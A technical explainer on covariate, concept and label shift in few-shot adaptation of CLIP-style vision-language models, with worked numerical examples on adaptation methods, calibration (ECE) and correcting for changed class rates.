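# Covariate shift in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models

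## Adapting a pre-trained model with a few labelled examples

Few-shot adaptation means fitting a large pre-trained model to a new task with a handful of labelled examples, usually one to sixteen per class in image classification. Most studies use CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI published in 2021, which scores how well an image and a piece of text match. Someone who wants to sort satellite pictures by land use, or photographs of aircraft by model, can start from CLIP and a few dozen labelled pictures instead of collecting thousands. The images the adapted model is then used on will rarely look quite like the ones the user labelled, or like the ones OpenAI gathered from the web. Statisticians call this change in inputs covariate shift if the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same.

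### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings in a shared space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both encoders on 400 million image-text pairs in batches of 32,768. For each batch, they computed the cosine similarity of every image with every text (the dot product of the two embeddings after scaling each to length one) and adjusted the encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the roughly one billion mismatched pairs.

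Nothing in this training mentions a fixed set of classes. To classify, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and compares the image with all of them. For an image $x$ with embedding $f$, and class texts with embeddings $w_1,\dots,w_C$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(f,w_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp\big(s\cos(f,w_j)\big)}.$$

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The scale $s$ is the inverse of the temperature. Radford and colleagues learned $s$ during training, with a cap at 100, and later work, including *LE-GDA* (Maniamfu, Kiketa and colleagues, 2026), uses 100.

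Suppose an image has cosine similarities of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.23 with the texts for dog, cat and fox. Multiplying by 100 gives scores of 28, 26 and 23. Relative to the largest, their exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.007. Dividing each by their sum, 1.142, gives probabilities of about 88% for dog, 12% for cat and under 1% for fox, so a difference of 0.02 in cosine similarity is enough to produce a confident prediction. With a scale of 10, the probabilities would be 41%, 34% and 25%. Dog has the highest probability at both scales, because the scale affects confidence but not accuracy.

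This is the zero-shot classifier, which is CLIP without any labelled examples. Radford and colleagues point out that it is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. The wording of the text therefore affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 object classes, replacing the bare class name with "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different wordings raised it by another 3.5.

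Zero-shot CLIP performed as well, on average, as a logistic regression that Radford and colleagues fitted to CLIP's image features with four labelled images per class. For individual datasets, they estimated that matching the zero-shot classifier took anywhere from less than one labelled image per class to 184. Zero-shot CLIP did poorly on satellite images, tumours in lymph-node tissue and German traffic signs, which are specialised tasks where users have the most reason to label images.

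### The K-shot protocol

Most papers test adaptation with the procedure that Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) adopted from the CLIP paper in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*. They drew $K$ labelled images per class, with $K$ equal to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, fitted the model to them, measured accuracy on the full test set, and averaged over three runs. They used eleven public datasets, including ImageNet, EuroSAT (satellite images in 10 classes), DTD (textures in 47 classes) and collections of pets, cars, flowers, food and aircraft. With $C$ classes, the adaptation sample holds $n = KC$ images, so "few-shot" can mean 10 images (EuroSAT with $K = 1$) or 16,000 (ImageNet with $K = 16$).

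In a harder variant, the user has labelled examples for only some of the classes, but the test covers all of them. *Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages*, by Farina, Mancini and colleagues, calls this base-to-novel adaptation and contrasts it with the all-to-all setting, in which every class has $K$ labelled examples.

The $K$ images are often not the only labelled ones used, because many methods have settings that their developers choose on a separate labelled validation set. Maniamfu and colleagues report doing this, and their rule for the size of that set allows up to 300 validation images per class on EuroSAT, even when the classifier is trained on only one. They also found that the reference code for GDA-CLIP, an earlier method, chose a setting for ImageNet on the same 50,000 images it then used for evaluation. A K-shot accuracy is therefore hard to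 interpret without knowing what other labelled images the method used.

### What each method changes

The oldest method is the linear probe, which freezes the image encoder, discards the class texts, and trains a linear classifier from scratch on the image features.

Prompt learning keeps both encoders frozen and replaces the words around the class name. CoOp (Context Optimization), Zhou and colleagues' method, replaces the words "a photo of a" with $M$ vectors of 512 numbers each, which need not correspond to real words. Training adjusts these vectors to reduce the classification loss on the labelled images, and the text encoder turns the vectors and class name into classifier weights as before. All classes normally share one set of vectors. A version that fits a separate set for each class mostly did worse than the shared one below eight shots.

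Adapters work on the features instead. The method of Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, passes the image embedding $f$ through a small two-layer network $A$ and blends the output with the original:

$$f^{*}=\alpha A(f)+(1-\alpha)f.$$

When $\alpha=0$, the method is identical to zero-shot CLIP. Gao and colleagues searched over $\alpha$ separately for each dataset and reported the best result, which somewhat overstates the method's performance.

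A cache dispenses with training altogether. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, store the embeddings of the labelled images as the rows of a matrix $F$ and their labels as the rows of a matrix $L$, with a single 1 in the column of the correct class. For a new image with embedding $f$, written as a row vector of length one, the scores are

$$\alpha\exp\big(-\beta(1-fF^{\top})\big)L+fW^{\top},$$

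where the rows of $W$ are the class-text embeddings. Each stored image casts a vote for its own class, the votes of similar images count for more, and the zero-shot scores come on top. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the votes and how fast they fade with distance. A trained version, Tip-Adapter-F, starts from the stored embeddings and then adjusts them by gradient descent.

The table gives the number of parameters each method fits for 16-shot ImageNet with CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. The counts follow from these dimensions and leave out bias terms. The accuracies come from Zhang and colleagues.

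| Method | What it fits | Numbers fitted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 0 | 60.33% |
| Linear probe | one weight per class and feature | 1,024,000 | 56.13% |
| CoOp, 16 shared vectors | inputs of the text encoder | 8,192 | 62.95% |
| CLIP-Adapter | a two-layer network on image features | 524,288 | 63.59% |
| Tip-Adapter | nothing (stores 16,000 embeddings) | 0 | 62.03% |
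| Tip-Adapter-F | the stored embeddings | 16,384,000 | 65.51% |

Tip-Adapter-F fits 1,024 parameters for every labelled image and performs best in this comparison, while the linear probe fits a sixteenth as many and performs worse than the classifier that has seen no labels. The methods' starting points seem to explain overfitting here better than the number of parameters they fit. The linear probe has to learn each class from sixteen images, whereas CLIP-Adapter and both versions of Tip-Adapter start with the classifier that the text encoder supplies.

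Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in both encoders, about 100 million in this version of CLIP. For years, researchers considered it hopeless with so few images. Gao and colleagues wrote that it would fail, and when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned only the image encoder on 16-shot ImageNet, accuracy fell from 58.18% to 18.28%. Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, attribute the failure to the optimizer. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, a common alternative, divides by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. With a handful of images, that estimate is too small, which makes the step too large. On three datasets at one shot, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times the size of SGD's. Shrinking it to match SGD's raised Adam's mean accuracy over six datasets and all five shot levels from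 14.51% to 76.03%, compared with 74.93% for SGD. Across the eleven datasets, full fine-tuning with SGD also beat CoOp and the other lightweight methods in the comparison.

That is good evidence that updating all the weights need not ruin CLIP, but it may not explain the older failure. The training recipe that Zhou and colleagues describe already uses SGD, at a learning rate twenty times that of Mrabah and colleagues. If Zhou and colleagues also used this recipe for the image encoder, Adam did not contribute to the collapse, and the step size may have been too large for another reason.

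Rankings also depend on how the methods are tested. *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) used one fixed configuration per trainable method for all datasets, with a larger image encoder (ViT-B/16) and a single image per class. Tip-Adapter-F, which ranked first in the table above, averaged 64.2%, compared with 64.1% for zero-shot CLIP. CoOp averaged 67.8%, and LoRA, which trains small low-rank corrections to the weight matrices, averaged 70.5%.

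### Three distributions and two gaps

All these accuracies are estimates of one quantity. Let $h$ be a classifier, $P$ a probability distribution over pairs of an input $x$ and its label $y$, and $\ell$ a loss function that puts a number on each mistake. The risk of $h$ under $P$ is its expected loss,

$$R_P(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute the expectation, so training reduces the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the $n$ labelled examples. The subscript specifies the distribution because a classifier's risk depends on it, and few-shot adaptation involves three distributions.

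The pre-training distribution is the distribution of image-caption pairs on which CLIP was trained. Radford and colleagues collected these pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query, so the distribution reflects these choices rather than the internet as a whole. The adaptation sample is the $KC$ labelled images, which come from their own distribution. The target distribution is the distribution of inputs and labels in the setting where the adapted model is used, and the user cares about the risk under this distribution.

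The target data can differ from the pre-training data, from the adaptation sample, or from both. For a land-use classifier, the first difference is present from the start, because satellite images are unlike most of the pictures that people post with captions. If its user adapts it with images of European farmland in summer and then runs it on African farmland in the dry season, the adaptation sample also differs from the target data, and a perfect fit to the labelled images would not correct for that.

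Theoretical work usually considers just two distributions, a source that supplies the labelled training data and a target. Either gap can be described this way, and the literature on CLIP uses the same few terms for both. Radford and colleagues describe zero-shot tests on some standard datasets as tests of robustness to "distribution shift". Since a zero-shot classifier has no adaptation sample, they can only mean the gap from pre-training to target. Zhang and colleagues call the same gap a "domain gap" and advise a larger $\alpha$ where it is large. Zhou and colleagues use "distribution shift" for the gap from adaptation sample to target, which they test by fitting CoOp to ImageNet photographs and evaluating it on sketches, paintings and deliberately difficult images of the same classes. Gao and colleagues mention "distribution shifting" in their account of earlier work without naming the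 two distributions.

The ambiguity matters in practice. In the standard all-to-all protocol, the $K$ images and the test images come from the same dataset, so they differ only through random sampling. High accuracy on the eleven datasets is evidence that a method can adapt CLIP from web images to textures or aircraft, but it is very little evidence of how the method will perform when incoming images later drift away from the labelled ones.

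### Confidence, and how to score it

Besides a class, CLIP's rule returns a probability for it, and a user may rely on that number to decide which predictions to check by hand. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of predictions that are right: of all the predictions made at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines by sorting $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width according to their confidence:

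$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}$ their average confidence.

For example, a classifier might make 100 predictions, grouped into two bins by confidence. The lower bin, for confidence up to 50%, holds 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.40, and 18 are correct, for an accuracy of 0.45. The upper bin holds 60 with an average confidence of 0.90, and 48 are correct, for an accuracy of 0.80. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is $0.4\times0.05+0.6\times0.10=0.08$, or 8 percentage points. Over all 100 predictions, average confidence (0.70) exceeds accuracy (0.66) by only 0.04, because the classifier is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one,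 and the errors partly cancel. ECE avoids this cancellation by using the absolute value of each bin's gap.

Calibration can change while accuracy stays the same, as the change of scale in the dog, cat and fox example showed. Adaptation can also improve accuracy while making calibration worse. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes CoOp as severely overconfident, with an ECE of 12.45 points.

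Suppose that only the inputs change between the labelled images and the images in use, and that any given image would have the same label in both settings. The rule to be learned is then the same, but problems can still arise. What goes wrong with the model's accuracy and confidence, and can a few labels fix it?

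## What covariate shift is, and where the definition is hard to apply

A joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$: how often each input turns up, and how likely each label is given the input. Write $p$ for the source distribution and $q$ for the target distribution. Covariate shift is the case where

$$q(x)\neq p(x)\quad\text{but}\quad q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x).$$

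Covariate shift gets its name from statistics, where an input variable is called a covariate. For a CLIP user, the source is usually the distribution from which the adaptation sample was drawn. "Source" has that meaning below unless the pre-training data are explicitly named.

Putting the factorisation into the definition of risk gives

$$R_Q(h)=\int q(x)\Big[\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\Big]dx.$$

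The bracket is the expected loss at a single input, which is the same in source and target. Only the weights $q(x)$ are new. A land-use classifier that errs mostly on cloudy images gets worse when clouds become more common, even though it treats each image as before. The best possible classifier, the one that makes the fewest errors, stays the same because it picks the label with the largest $p(y\mid x)$ at each input, regardless of $p(x)$.

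Under covariate shift, a classifier's error rate can rise even if it remains the best possible classifier. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with one input $x$ and two labels, where $p(y=1\mid x)=1/(1+e^{-x/0.2})$. Source inputs form two bell curves of variance 0.5, centred at −2 and 2, and in the target the centres move to −1 and 1. In both settings the best rule is to predict $y=1$ whenever $x$ is above zero. If the two groups are equally common, this rule is wrong on about 0.5% of source inputs and 6% of target inputs, because more target inputs fall near zero, where both labels are almost equally likely. No adaptation method can remove this increase in error, because the rule is already the best one for the target.

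### Origin of the term, and concept shift

Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He considered sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed cases are distributed differently from the population, and proposed weighting the observations to correct for this. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, brought the subject together for machine learning. It uses "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions in training and use, and treats covariate shift as the simpler case in which $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Amos Storkey's opening chapter illustrates this with lung cancer. If a public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, the risk for a person with given smoking habits does not change, leaving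 aside passive smoking and hidden common causes.

Researchers did not use the term consistently. A 2012 survey by Moreno-Torres, Chawla and colleagues collected definitions of covariate shift from the literature. Some require a fixed $p(y\mid x)$, some mention only the inputs, and one, from a 2009 article by Cieslak and Chawla, requires $p(y\mid x)$ to change. The survey corrected this last definition, which is the opposite of the usual meaning.

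A change in $p(y\mid x)$ is called concept shift. Suppose a forestry agency raises the tree cover an area needs to count as forest from 10% to 30%. The satellite images don't change, but some of them now have a different correct label, so a classifier that used to label them correctly is now wrong. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term for cases where $p(x)$ stays fixed. They thought it was rarer for $p(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ to change together, and considered that case impossible to solve at the time. In the broader usage, any change in $p(y\mid x)$ counts as concept shift, even if $p(x)$ changes too.

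They also restrict covariate shift to problems where the input causes the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether a transaction is fraud. This restriction is hard to apply to images, because the dog in front of the camera causes the photograph, which in turn causes an annotator to label it "dog". The preface of the 2009 book defines covariate shift by probabilities alone, so its definition doesn't require deciding whether the image causes the label.

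The definition is easy to break without noticing, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues do in a later example. They describe two classes as bell curves centred at −1.5 and 1.5 in the source and at −1.5 and 0.5 in the target. They state that $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged and conclude that covariate shift has moved the optimal boundary between the classes. Covariate shift cannot move that boundary, because the boundary depends only on $p(y\mid x)$. With a variance of 0.5 and equally common classes, $p(y=1\mid x)$ at $x=-0.25$ rises from 18% to 73%, so the example contains concept shift.

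### Inputs that the source never produces

Suppose the adaptation sample consists of photographs, and the target distribution $q$ includes pencil sketches that have probability zero under the source distribution $p$. Covariate shift requires $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$ for the sketches too, but *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that $p(y\mid x)$ has no determinate value there.

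Their argument starts from the fact that probability theory defines a conditional probability only through its averages. For every set of inputs $B$, it has to satisfy

$$P(y=1,\ x\in B)=\int_B p(y=1\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

In a region $Z$ where the source density $p(x)$ is 0, the integrand is zero whatever value $p(y=1\mid x)$ takes. Replacing that value with any constant $c$ between 0 and 1 therefore gives an equally valid conditional probability for the source. But $Z$ has positive probability under the target distribution, so the choice of $c$ changes the average of $p(y=1\mid x)$ over the target. If 30% of target inputs lie in $Z$ and $p(y=1\mid x)$ averages 0.5 over the other 70%, the target average is $0.7\times0.5+0.3c$, which can be anything from 0.35 to 0.65.

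People know what a sketch of a dog shows, and the assumption regains meaning only if it relies on a labelling rule defined independently of the source distribution, such as the answer a competent annotator would give for any image. Source data cannot show whether the target follows that rule where the source has no images. Chen and Xia point out that several fields exclude this situation by assumption. Causal inference has its positivity condition, and importance sampling requires the supports to overlap.

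Chen and Xia's own repair is to compare each target input with source inputs near it. They find the pairs with optimal transport, a method for working out the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. A transport plan $\gamma$ specifies how much probability goes from each source input $x_S$ to each target input $x_T$. They choose the plan $\gamma^*$ that minimises the average distance moved plus $\beta$ times an entropy penalty, which favours plans that spread probability over many pairs and makes the best plan unique when $\beta>0$. The size of the concept shift is then the average difference between the label distributions of paired inputs,

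$$S=\int W_1\big(p(\cdot\mid x_S),\,q(\cdot\mid x_T)\big)\,d\gamma^*(x_S,x_T).$$

$W_1$ is itself a transport distance. When all class labels are at distance one from each other, it is the share of probability that has to move between labels. Every $x_S$ in the plan comes from the source and every $x_T$ from the target, so the calculation never uses the arbitrary values.

A drawback is that $S$ no longer measures only a change in the labelling rule. Chen and Xia prove that it equals the ordinary measure of concept shift when $\beta=0$, labels are deterministic and the two input distributions coincide, so that there is no covariate shift. Suppose instead that the input distributions differ, with all source inputs at 0.2 and all target inputs at 0.5, while $p(y=1\mid x)=x$ holds everywhere. Only one pairing is possible, and the label distributions of the paired inputs differ by 0.3. $S$ is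 therefore 0.3, although the labelling rule is the same in both settings. A positive $\beta$ adds to the problem, because the plan then pairs some inputs with different neighbours even when nothing has shifted.

Chen and Xia trained a network on 60 families of enzymes to predict the temperature at which an enzyme loses its structure, tested it on 120 other families, and attributed its failures to large concept shift between families. They may be right, but some of the concept shift they measured could arise because the families occupy different parts of the input space, even if the same rule relates inputs to labels in all of them. The estimate also requires labels from the target. Noisy labels inflate it because it compares individual labels, which can differ even when drawn from the same distribution. If a label has two equally likely values, two draws differ half the time. Chen and Xia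 prove an upper bound on this excess, which is zero when labels are deterministic.

### Features that leave something out

Chen and Xia's theory works the same way whether $x$ is the raw input or a representation that a network computes from it. They measured shifts between photographs and other styles of picture in the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. But the same shift can be a covariate shift under one choice of $x$ and not under the other.

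Suppose each input consists of two independent bits, $a$ and $b$, and its label is $y=a\ \mathrm{XOR}\ b$, which is 1 exactly when the bits differ. In both the source and the target, $a$ is 1 with probability 0.5, but $b$ is 1 with probability 0.1 in the source and 0.9 in the target.

| $a$ | $b$ | $y$ | Source probability | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
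| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

For the full input, this is pure covariate shift, because the same rule determines the label from $a$ and $b$ in both the source and the target. Now suppose the features keep only $a$. When $a=1$, the label is 1 exactly when $b=0$, so $p(y=1\mid a=1)$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The best source classifier on this feature predicts $y=a$, and its accuracy falls from 90% in the source to 10% in the target. The distribution of $a$ and the share of each class stay the same, so a user who monitors only the features and the class frequencies would not detect the change. In terms of the features, this is concept shift even in the narrow sense of Moreno-Torres and colleagues.

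For features $z$ computed from $x$, the general relation is

$$p(y\mid z)=\int p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid z)\,dx.$$

The factor $p(x\mid z)$ is the distribution of inputs that share the feature value $z$. If it changes, $p(y\mid z)$ can change too, unless the features retain everything in the input that bears on the label. In that case, all inputs with the same $z$ have the same label probabilities, so their proportions don't matter.

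A linear probe or a Tip-Adapter cache receives only CLIP's image embedding. Suppose the embedding loses the faint furrows that distinguish fallow fields from bare ground. If most brown patches are fields in the adaptation sample but bare ground in the target, $p(y\mid x)$ can stay the same for whole images while the most likely label for a given embedding changes from field to bare ground. Storkey describes this kind of shift, in which data come from several unrecorded sources whose proportions change. In the XOR example, $b$ is the unrecorded source. He adds that the easier it is to identify the source from the input, the less the change in proportions matters.

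### Sketches and re-collected photographs

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* introduces covariate shift with the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons. This is much like adapting CLIP on ImageNet photographs and testing it on sketches.

The shift from ImageNet photographs to ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, can be called covariate shift, but the term is nearly uninformative here. If the source and target supports share no images, the two labelling rules cannot disagree on any input, so the definition is met whatever labels the drawings have. People presumably mean that an annotator would apply the class names to drawings as to photographs. That is mostly plausible, though ImageNet has separate classes for red and white wolves, and a pencil outline may fit either.

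Storkey's notion of domain shift describes the case better. He assumes an unobserved underlying input $x_0$, which here is the animal or object itself. The classifier receives $x=f(x_0)$, and the map $f$ changes from a camera in one setting to a pencil in the other. The relation between the picture and the label can change even though the relation between the object and its label does not. Storkey's examples include lighting, which can make the same pixel value represent a different surface. ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, is also an example of domain shift.

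The support problem also depends on which distribution counts as the source. CLIP's pre-training pairs came from the web, which has plenty of captioned drawings, so sketches may well lie within the support of the pre-training distribution but outside that of the adaptation sample.

ImageNet-V2 consists of newly collected photographs for the original classes, so its images look much more like the source. Here the doubt concerns how the collectors chose and labelled them. Let $v=1$ mean that an image enters the dataset. Bayes' rule gives, for the images that got in,

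$$p(y\mid x,v=1)=\frac{P(v=1\mid x,y)\,p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}P(v=1\mid x,y')\,p(y'\mid x)}.$$

If selection depends only on the image, the selection probability $P(v=1\mid x,y)$ is the same for every label and cancels, so $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged and any resulting shift is covariate shift. If selection also depends on the label, $p(y\mid x)$ can change. For example, suppose 60% of annotators would label a blurred picture "cat" and 40% would label it "fox", and the collectors keep it with probability 0.9 if it is labelled "cat" and 0.3 if it is labelled "fox". Then $0.54/(0.54+0.12)$, or 82%, of the retained examples are labelled "cat". Storkey gives a similar example in which researchers discard illegible handwritten characters. If people write some characters less clearly than others, this cleaning step depends on the label.

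Two datasets with the same class list can therefore differ in $p(y\mid x)$ because their makers set different thresholds for what counts as a clear example. It would be safer to call ImageNet-V2 a dataset shift of unknown composition than a covariate shift. The problem is worse for ImageNet-A, whose photographs are deliberately difficult, if its collectors kept pictures that an existing classifier got wrong. If that classifier answered "cat" for the blurred picture, the collectors would keep only the examples labelled "fox".

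### New class names

Papers on CLIP often report base-to-novel adaptation, where some test classes have no labelled images, alongside tests on sketches and re-collected photographs. But base-to-novel adaptation changes the task. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define a classification problem by its features, its class variable and their joint distribution. If the list of classes changes, $p(y\mid x)$ and $q(y\mid x)$ are probabilities over different sets of labels, so the requirement that they be equal does not apply.

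This can happen even when the images stay the same. In the earlier example with dog, cat and fox, "cat" had a probability of 12%. If the user deletes "dog" from the list, the model, with the same weights, gives "cat" a probability of 95% for the same image.

One can force the case into the framework by treating all the old and new class names as a single label set. If each image has exactly one correct name in that set, moving from old classes to new ones formally counts as covariate shift, with supports that do not overlap. This runs into the difficulty that Chen and Xia identified, since labelled pictures of cars and aircraft do not determine $p(y\mid x)$ for flowers. An adapted CLIP model can still do well on flowers, but it relies on what its text encoder learned in pre-training.

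### What data can check

Checking whether $p(x)$ has changed is the easiest part, because it takes no labels. A user can train a small classifier to tell source images from target images, and if it beats chance on held-out images, the distributions differ. Measuring the distance between samples needs more care, because Chen and Xia show that the standard estimate of transport distance makes two samples from the same distribution look far apart when the inputs have many dimensions. The excess shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many examples. They correct for this by splitting each sample into halves, measuring the squared distance between the halves of one sample, and subtracting that from the squared distance between samples.

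Unlabelled target images cannot confirm that $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged, however many there are, because swapping all the target labels would leave the images the same. Storkey holds that a practitioner who can get some labelled cases from the setting of use would be negligent not to check the model on them, and that even a few are very informative. Labelled cases can refute the assumption. In the XOR example, a user who labels 20 target inputs with $a=1$ would expect about 18 of them to have $y=1$ under the source rule, but would find about two. Real images rarely repeat, so the comparison has to pool similar ones, which requires judging which images are similar enough.

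Target labels help in comparing the source and target labeling rules only where the two supports overlap. Elsewhere, they show the target rule, which may be all the user needs, but there is no source value to compare it with.

Even a clear refutation of covariate shift in terms of the features doesn't identify the cause. Suppose that $b$ stays rare in the target but the labelling rule reverses, so that $y$ is now 1 when the two bits agree. Then $p(y=1\mid a=1)$ is again 0.1, and the joint distribution of $a$ and $y$ is the same as when the rule stays fixed and $b$ becomes common. The first case is concept shift and the second is covariate shift, but the user can only tell them apart by looking at $b$ in the full inputs.

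## How label shift differs from covariate shift

Label shift is the mirror image of covariate shift. The class rates change, but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution:

$$q(y)\neq p(y)\quad\text{but}\quad q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y).$$

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August, on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. The following January, it predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. An outbreak makes pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray, so $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. But $p(y\mid x)$ changes, because a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia during an outbreak than in summer. A classifier that learned the summer rate will predict "healthy" too often when the X-ray is unclear.

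### Correcting for new class rates

Bayes' rule gives $q(y\mid x)=q(y)\,p(x\mid y)/q(x)$ in the target and $p(x\mid y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x)/p(y)$ in the source. Substituting the second into the first gives

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\cdot\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y\mid x).$$

The factor $p(x)/q(x)$ is the same for every class, so it disappears once the probabilities have to sum to one:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\frac{q(y')}{p(y')}\,p(y'\mid x)}.$$

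The correction for label shift needs no retraining. It multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the new class rate $q(y)$ to the old rate $p(y)$, then renormalises. For a softmax classifier, this means adding $\log\big(q(y)/p(y)\big)$ to the score of each class, which can change the predicted class as well as the confidence.

The standard K-shot protocol produces label shift because drawing $K$ images from each of $C$ classes gives every class a rate of $1/C$, regardless of how often the class appears in use. Lipton and colleagues remark that vision systems commonly train on balanced classes, although the true rates are rarely uniform. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a medical example, a case-control study in which half the participants have the disease because the researchers recruited them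 in that proportion.

In both cases the label alone decides which examples enter the sample, so the selection probability cancels out of $p(x\mid y)$, just as it cancels out of $p(y\mid x)$ when selection depends on the image alone. If the $K$ images of each class are drawn at random from the target's images of that class, the adaptation sample is a label-shifted version of the target.

Correcting for label shift can change a prediction a lot. Suppose a user fits a classifier to 16 images of quarries and 16 of construction sites, and the classifier gives a new image an 80% probability of showing a quarry. If only 2% of the images in use show quarries and the rest show construction sites, the ratios of each class's frequency in use to its frequency in training are 0.04 and 1.96. The corrected probability is then $0.032/(0.032+0.392)$, or about 7.5%. This assumes that the 80% was accurate for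 balanced classes. It may not be for an adapted CLIP model, whose probabilities also depend on what the text encoder learned in pre-training.

### Two explanations for the same images

Suppose a classifier sorts satellite images into forest ($y=1$) and pasture ($y=0$) by a single feature, whether the image is dark ($x=1$) or light ($x=0$). Half of the source images show forest, and 80% of the forest images and 20% of the pasture images are dark. A dark image then has an 80% chance of showing forest, and a light image has a 20% chance. The most accurate rule labels dark images forest and light images pasture, which is right 80% of the time.

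In the target, 74% of images are dark, and the user has no target labels. One explanation is covariate shift. The supplier may now send more dark images, whatever they show. In that case, the chance of forest given a dark or a light image stays the same, so the forest rate is $0.74\times0.8+0.26\times0.2=0.644$, and the old rule is still the best.

The other possible explanation is label shift, meaning that the new region has more forest. If the forest rate is $\pi$, the share of dark images is $0.8\pi+0.2(1-\pi)$, which equals 0.74 only when $\pi=0.9$. The ratios $q(y)/p(y)$ are then 1.8 for forest and 0.2 for pasture. For a light image, the correction gives forest a probability of $0.36/(0.36+0.16)=0.69$. Even light images now probably show forest, so the best rule is to predict forest every time.

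| In the target | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of forest | 0.644 | 0.90 |
| $q(y=1\mid x=1)$ | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| $q(y=1\mid x=0)$ | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| $q(x=1\mid y=1)$ | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| $q(x=1\mid y=0)$ | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy of the old rule | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of always predicting forest | 0.644 | 0.90 |

More unlabelled images would not help distinguish the two explanations, because both imply that exactly 74% are dark. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, notes more generally that without target labels nobody can know beforehand which of the two shifts has occurred, although the two assumptions usually lead to clearly different estimates.

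Leaving the classifier alone under label shift misses a 10-point gain in accuracy, while applying the label-shift correction under covariate shift lowers accuracy by 15.6 points, from 80% to 64.4%. A user who is sure that one of the two has happened, and who cares only about accuracy, should apply the correction only if label shift is at least 61% likely.

The classifier's stated confidence can also be wrong, and ECE can miss the error. The uncorrected classifier is 80% confident about every image. Under label shift, it classifies 97% of dark images and 31% of light ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of exactly 80%. All its predictions fall into the same confidence bin, so its ECE is zero. If the user applies the correction under covariate shift, average confidence is 90%, accuracy is 64.4%, and ECE is 25.6 points.

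Unlabelled images can sometimes rule out label shift. In this example, any mix of forest and pasture gives between 20% and 80% dark images, so label shift alone cannot produce a target with 90% dark images. Unlabelled images can never rule out covariate shift if every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source, because a fixed $p(y\mid x)$ is compatible with any distribution over those inputs.

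### How many labels separate the two

Labelled target images can settle whether the shift is label shift or covariate shift, but a class-balanced sample is inefficient for this. The user fixes the class rates when drawing the sample, so it provides information about $q(x\mid y)$ but not about the target's class rates. In the example, 20% of pasture images are dark under label shift and 42% under covariate shift, so 16 pasture images would include about three dark ones in the first case and about seven in the second. A user who concludes that the shift is covariate shift whenever at least five are dark will be wrong 20% of the time under label shift and 14% of the time under covariate shift.

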